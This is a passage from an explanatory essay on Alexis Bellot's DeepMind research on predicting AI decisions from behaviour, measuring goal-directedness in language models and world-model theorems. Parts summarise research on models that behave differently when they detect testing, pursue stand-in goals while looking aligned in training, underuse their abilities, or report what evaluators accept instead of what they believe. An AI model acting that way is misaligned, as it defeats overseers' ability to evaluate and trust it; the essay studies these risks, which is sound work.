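| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

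Both models reproduce the original environment exactly, so an AI with either one is grounded and prefers decision 1 there. Under do(Z = 1), an AI with model A still prefers decision 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, while an AI with model B switches to decision 0, by 0.8 to 0.4. We cannot tell which AI we have by observing it in the original environment. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, and differ only about patients nobody has observed with a blood pressure of 1.

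### When a decision can be ruled out

The example also gives bounds on the success rate that a grounded AI expects from decision d. As with the invented hospital, the observed outcomes still hold in cases where Z would have been z anyway, and the other cases could turn out either way. The expected rate is therefore at least P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) and at most 1 − P_d(Z = z, Y = 0), where the subscript means that the AI takes decision d.

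We can be sure that the AI will not choose a decision d\* if the lowest possible value for some other decision d is above the highest possible value for d\*. This is the first theorem of Bellot and colleagues, in the simple case of a yes-or-no outcome and no further information about the patient. Decision d\* is ruled out if and only if, for some d,

$$P_d(Z=z, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(Z=z, Y=0) - 1 > 0.$$

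The left-hand side is the smallest advantage of d over d\* in any world model that fits the data. It is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 for decision 1 over decision 0, and 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8 for decision 0 over decision 1. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either decision. The data are still informative, since without them both figures would be −1.

Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that Z was already 1 for 90% of patients. With decision d, 80% of all patients had Z = 1 and a good outcome. With d\*, 70% of all patients had Z = 1 and a bad outcome. Then under do(Z = 1), d must succeed at least 80% of the time, and d\* can succeed at most 30% of the time. The formula gives 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, so the observer can be certain that a grounded AI will not choose d\*.

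The condition can be hard to meet. Both terms count only cases in which Z already had the value z, so they cannot add up to more than one unless z occurred in over half the cases, averaged across the two decisions. In the medical example, z occurred in 40% of cases, so no pattern of outcomes could have excluded a decision. The full theorem also allows questions about a particular group of patients, for which the condition is stricter. Excluding a decision for a group that makes up a tenth of patients requires z to have occurred in more than nine-tenths of all cases, if the decision affects neither Z nor who is in the group. The theorem therefore helps most when the new conditions were already common, but safety teams usually worry about rare ones.

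An observer can set tighter limits if the AI is also grounded in environments where someone has already fixed some of the variables in question. The observer can then take the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across all the environments. In the environments with fixed variables, only the variables that were not fixed need to have taken the right values often enough.

### Vaguer shifts, fairness and harm

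A deployer often knows that something will change but not how. Bellot and colleagues proved that if the AI learns only that the mechanism behind some variable has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the data. The AI might assume any change, so the smallest possible advantage of one decision over another is −1 for every pair.

Knowing how common each kind of case will be in the new setting helps with prediction. Suppose the medical AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1. Then the two figures are at least −0.55 and −1, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when a drug sets Z to 1 for everyone. This bound isn't tight, so the AI may be more predictable than the bound implies.

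The next results are about whether the AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. A decision is counterfactually fair if, according to the world model, people in one group would have done equally well had they belonged to another. If people in the first group have an average outcome of 0.6, the expected difference from switching groups can be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. The range always includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the AI "intends" to be unfair, in the paper's sense. The range is also always one unit wide, so an observer can't conclude that the AI is close to fair either. This is a problem for the essay's example about age and work, which involves a belief of this kind that an observer can't infer from behaviour.

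In an appendix, Bellot and his co-authors contrast this with direct discrimination, which is measured by changing the protected attribute and holding everything else fixed. They show that behaviour does constrain this quantity, but the range their formula gives also always includes zero, because the two groups' shares of the cases can't add up to more than 100%. An observer therefore could not establish direct discrimination from behaviour alone either.

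Perceived harm is easier to determine. Here, a decision harms someone if that person would have been better off under a default decision. In the original medical environment, decision 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and decision 0 for 40%. If the default is decision 1, an AI that gives everyone decision 0 must believe that it harms at least 20% of patients and at most 60%. The figure is 40% in both Model A and Model B. (The printed formula mistakenly uses the chosen decision's success rate instead of its failure rate.) The lower limit on perceived harm is above zero whenever the chosen decision does worse on average than the default.

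### Relaxing the assumptions

Real AI systems have mistaken beliefs, do not always choose the best option, and may have goals that differ from what their designers intended. Bellot and colleagues discuss each of these problems, mostly using the example of the medical AI and the drug that sets Z to 1.

| Assumption about the AI | Smallest advantage of decision 1 | Smallest advantage of decision 0 |
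|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, intended goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Related but different goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |

For imperfect beliefs, they let the AI's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, so no event's probability is off by more than 0.1. They estimated the worst case by sampling many such distributions and keeping the lowest value found. This random search seems to have missed the minimum, since direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9. The approximation makes the worst case look milder than it is, as happened with the classifier bounds the year before.

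An AI that maximises imperfectly may not detect that one option is slightly better than another, so the observer rules out a decision only if its disadvantage exceeds some threshold. In the invented example, d\* has a disadvantage of at least 0.5, so it stays excluded for any threshold below 0.5.

The case of a different goal matters most for safety, because an AI that learned to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal could look well-behaved during training. If nothing links the AI's goal to the observed outcome, prediction is impossible. Bellot and his co-authors assume that whenever the outcome is good, the AI also counts it as good with a probability of at least 90%. This narrows the range, but the smallest advantage becomes 0.9 × P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) − 1, which is always negative, so this assumption alone can never rule out a decision. In the invented example, the smallest advantage falls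 from 0.5 to −0.28. The observer also needs to know how the AI regards failures. If it counts at least 90% of those as failures too, the smallest advantage is 0.72 + 0.63 − 1 = 0.35, and d\* is excluded again.

Causal knowledge, by contrast, makes prediction easier. If both we and the AI know that blood pressure and outcome have no hidden common cause once we account for some recorded variable, the bounds become strictly tighter. As in Bellot's earlier work, someone has to supply that knowledge, and it has to be correct.

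The theorems also assume that the observer has seen every decision tried in every kind of case, which excludes an AI that always acts the same way in the same circumstances. They assume unlimited data and a system without feedback loops, and they cover every world model that fits the data, however contrived. Yoshua Bengio and others had instead weighted rival theories by their probability, and Bellot and his co-authors name the lack of such weights as a possible limitation.

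They hope the results will help justify work on designing and inferring world models. The theorems show that outside observation is often not enough, but the paper does not establish whether anyone can extract a world model from inside a large AI system.

### Evidence from language models

The main text contains no experiments on trained AI models, and Bellot and colleagues call the work "mostly theoretical in nature" in the conference version. Nobody appears to have tested the bounds on a trained system since, but later studies are relevant to the assumptions.

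One assumption is that a consistent set of beliefs guides what an AI does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a version of this assumption in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per area, they gave each language model 16 differently worded questions and decisions. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief in a yes-or-no fact, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of decision and whole areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their method.

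This supports attributing beliefs to capable models, but much less so to weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief separately for each case, from answers about that case. They did not try to predict what a model would come to believe after an intervention, so their work does not test Bellot's question. They also found that beliefs shift while a model reasons, which makes it difficult to assign it one fixed world model.

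*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tests whether the hidden characteristics of simulated language-model agents can be inferred from over 1.5 million behaviour sequences. The best methods identified what an agent was pursuing 98 to 100% of the time, but its "belief system" only 34% of the time. This term means how an agent interprets its objectives, not what it believes about cause and effect, so the result is only loosely related to Bellot's.

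*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) is a closer parallel. It is a theoretical paper about models whose behaviour depends on signs that they are being tested. The results of a finite set of tests may then be consistent with both a well-aligned model and one that behaves differently outside the tests. Bellot's first theorem leads to the same conclusion. If Z = 1 means "this is not a test", and Z was never 1 during testing, every decision could have any success rate from 0 to 1.

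Bellot and his co-authors did not use an AI's statements about what it would do as evidence, because what a system says may not match what it does. Smolin and Wilder, however, found that the probabilities capable models stated were fairly good measures of their inferred beliefs. But Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Everitt and Richens, proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that no training strategy can guarantee honest answers if its feedback depends only on behaviour. An agent that reports what it believes and one that reports what its evaluators would accept give the same answers as long as the evaluators are right, so even perfect feedback during training cannot distinguish them. Their answers may differ later, on questions the evaluators cannot check.

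## Joint work on goal-directedness and world models, 2025 to 2026

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* is largely about what an observer can't learn by watching an AI. In 2025 Bellot was also third author of two papers about what behaviour can reveal. Tom Everitt and the University of Chicago's Cristina Gârbacea led one, which measures how fully language models use their abilities. Jonathan Richens led the other, which proves that sufficiently capable agents must have learned how their environment works.

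### Measuring unused ability

When an AI system does a task badly, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Earlier work on AI systems often equated goal-directedness with success at the task, which mixes up the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the capabilities it has towards a given goal, and score it as

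$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{full capability} - \text{random}}.$$

Here "actual" is the system's average performance, "random" is the average from choosing actions at random, and "full capability" is the best average a system with the same abilities could reach.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Its towers average 17 cm, and random pairs average 15 cm. If it measured the blocks as accurately as it can, its towers would average 19 cm. The score is (17 − 15)/(19 − 15) = 0.5. If the model were so poor at measuring that 17 cm was the best it could manage, the same towers would score 1, so a weak model can get a full score on a task it does badly.

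Nobody can observe the "full capability" figure directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it from subtasks. For the tower task, they asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each of which took the true block heights from a tower task, added a recorded error to each height, picked the two blocks that looked tallest and noted the pair's true height. The average of these true heights is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully during the tower task as it does when measuring is its only task.

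All the tasks took place in a simple world of blocks described in text. Blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The models were told they could measure a block repeatedly to get a better estimate.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
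| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, with random disruptions to some actions and irrelevant Wikipedia text as a distraction | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without being given the heights | All of the above |

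The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models failed to use their full abilities on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the data are consistent with both reaching a full score. The shortfall was clearest in measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went on to build poor towers.

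Everitt and colleagues checked whether the drop came from long conversations, which can degrade a model's performance, and found that it did not. The scores also did not just track ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their scores were low. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a stable property of a model.

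The team also found that telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, while telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, performance stayed well below the estimate for full capability. The published comparison covers only Gemini 2.0 Flash on the information-gathering task, so it is weak evidence about how models in general respond to such prompts.

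The method depends on the subtasks measuring ability accurately. If a model also holds back on the subtasks, the method underestimates its ability and its score is too high. If it doesn't see how the subtasks fit together, its score is too low, because poor planning looks like lack of effort. The transcripts suggest that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Everitt and colleagues also note that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to be brief or to finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block many times. All the evidence comes from one artificial environment, and they suggest that a proper test would need hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

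It is also unclear whether a high score is good, because a system that never uses its full abilities is less useful, while one that pursues its goal by any available means is dangerous. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train directly for a higher score, but judge that the value of a clear picture of the risk outweighs this drawback.

### Later evidence on goal-directedness

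All eight models are now well out of date, and the team had to leave out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, though the method could still apply to them.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They cite the results in *Limits* as one reason why behaviour alone isn't enough. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They gave the model a full view of a grid with walls, and its task was to reach a goal square.

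The model's moves got worse as the grids became larger and more crowded, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It also handled intermediate goals well, succeeding every time it needed a key to open a door. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

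They then trained probes, small programs that extract specific information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Before the model reasoned about its move, its activity held more information about the layout and longer plans, while afterwards it held mostly information about the next step.

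A researcher can use a map of this kind to examine whether a bad move was a sensible response to a mistaken picture of the grid, which a behavioural score can't show. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the study tested one fairly small model in a very simple setting.

### Two theorems about what agents must learn

The other joint paper, which circulated as *General agents contain world models*, is about whether an agent can be good at many tasks without having learned how its environment works. It appeared at ICML in July 2025 as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The official record does not list Bellot, but the conference slides by Richens, Abel and colleagues list him as the third of four authors.

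The 2025 theorem, in which the environment stays the same and the agent's goals vary, is a companion to Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem about distribution shift. In the 2024 theorem, the agent has a fixed and known objective, and the environment changes through a large family of interventions. If the agent's choices stay close to optimal after every change, an observer who knows those choices can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment.

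An agent needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and a buzzer at the same moment. An agent that uses the button for various purposes needs to know only that both will come on. If someone may disconnect the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the buzzer gets its power through the lamp. The 2025 theorem guarantees knowledge of what an action will do, and the 2024 theorem guarantees knowledge of the causal links between its effects.

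### How an either-or goal reveals a probability

The environment in the 2025 theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with some probability P. An observer wants to find P by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

For example, the observer might ask a robot to make ten attempts to get through a door that sticks. Before its first attempt, the robot must press a red or a blue button. It achieves the goal if it presses red and gets through at most k times, or presses blue and gets through more than k times. If the robot is good at achieving goals, it will press the button for whichever result is more likely.

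1. Set k to 0. Unless the door almost never opens, the robot should press blue.
2. Raise k by one and ask again, until the robot switches to red.
3. Divide the value of k at the switch by the number of attempts.

If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of getting through at most six times is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect robot therefore switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7. The observer can work this out from the robot's choice of button alone, without seeing it try the door.

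Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. For every goal up to a certain complexity, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The complexity, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence of subgoals. The error in the estimate is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when n = 11 and 0.07 when n = 101. Each attempt at the door takes two steps (go to the door, then get through or fail to), and the button adds one step in total, so n = 11 allows five attempts and n = 101 allows fifty. Even an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9) gives P to within 0.22 when n = 101.

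The exception is an agent that pursues only immediate goals, which the next state either satisfies or doesn't. Such an agent can perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. If one door opens more often than another, the agent needs to know which one, but not whether they open 60% and 50% of the time or 90% and 10%. Richens and his co-authors proved that such an agent's choices place no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

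### The experiment and its limits

They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on increasing amounts of random experience, repeating the training ten times, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

Every agent failed completely on some goals at every level of complexity tested. This makes δ equal to 1, which breaks the theorem's main assumption and makes its guarantee worthless. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula. This is encouraging because no realistic agent is good at everything, but it is an observation from one small environment, not a proof.

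The method would also be too laborious for most interesting environments, which have far too many states. Even this environment has 2,000 transition probabilities (20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible results), and trying every value of k for fifty attempts would take about 100,000 questions.

The ICML page for *General agents need world models* summarizes the result for non-specialists as "no capability without understanding", which is a little stronger than the theorem. The proof shows that the agent's choices contain enough information for someone else to reconstruct the environment's dynamics, but not that the agent has a separate model inside it or consults one when it plans. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the environment and never chooses at random.

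The theorem does not contradict *Limits* either. *Limits* considers an observer who watches an agent pursue one goal and wants to know what it believes about conditions it may never have met. The theorem lets the observer set any number of goals, but the observer learns only about the environment in which the agent is already competent. The procedure recovers the true dynamics of that environment, which might differ from the agent's own view of them. It would recover that view if the agent acted almost optimally by the standard of its own world model, but this assumes that the agent has one.

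### Work that builds on the theorems

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed some of the 2025 theorem's assumptions, extending it to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that choose at random. For the latter, δ must be below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons always does at least half as well as the best robot, yet its choices carry no information about the door. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

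Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Written out in full, the goal with ten attempts at the door lists all 1,024 possible orders of successes and failures, divided between the two buttons. The new proof needs only goals that combine two sequences. The error also falls faster as n grows.

The requirement that an agent be competent at every task has drawn more criticism. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that a single weakness can ruin a worst-case guarantee even if it doesn't affect most of what the agent does. A web agent might handle nearly every page well but fail at a rare step that a long plan depends on. The paper therefore looks for guarantees about particular tasks. Richens is also a co-author of *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), which adapts the 2025 proof to language models with partial world models.

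Both theorems also assume that someone tells the agent which goal or environment it is facing, and the observer reconstructs the model by varying that information. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops this assumption. Its agent sees only its own past observations and actions, so any information it has about its situation must be in its memory. This is closer to how deployed AI systems operate, since they often have to detect changes without being told.

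Extracting a model in practice is still unsolved. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, lists it among its open problems and notes that the 2024 method needs unlimited, exact answers from the agent. It also asks whether two models that make identical predictions must use concepts that translate into each other. If not, an observer could recover an AI's predictions without understanding its concepts. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, proposes to work out when algorithms can recover causal knowledge from an agent.

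A world model can also be accurate and still mislead the agent that relies on it. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027), a paper for a conference in May 2027, describes an agent that has often seen a shipment follow a payment update. If some hidden factor usually causes both, the agent will predict the sequence correctly but be wrong about what happens when it makes the update itself. Song and Cai prove that more data of the same kind can't remove this error, which is another case of unobserved confounding. In their experiments, adding causal structure helped most with tasks involving software tools, where one step directly determines which others are possible.

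### Bellot's current position

Both joint papers belong to a continuing programme at DeepMind. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, which covers the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list the world-model theorem and the work on goal-directedness under "Causal Alignment". They say the team hopes to develop them into a general theory of what behaviour reveals about agents, with practical tools. They don't name Bellot, so it is unclear from the summary whether he is still involved.

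The latest dated confirmation that Bellot works at DeepMind is the programme for *From Causal Models to AI Safety Guarantees*, an invited talk he gave on 18 July 2025 at an ICML workshop on scaling up intervention models. His undated website also describes him as a research scientist there, in London. He writes that he wants to use the study of causality to improve data-based decisions and to "guarantee the safety and alignment of AI algorithms". He keeps a list of open technical projects on causality and AI safety, and invites people to work on them with him.

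Bellot has also worked outside safety. *FunBO*, a paper at the same conference that he co-wrote with Silvia Chiappa and others, is about automatically discovering rules for choosing which experiment to run next. Neither ML Anthology nor the fuller index RankDBLP lists a 2026 paper by him, although such indexes can be slow or incomplete. There is no public sign that he has changed jobs.
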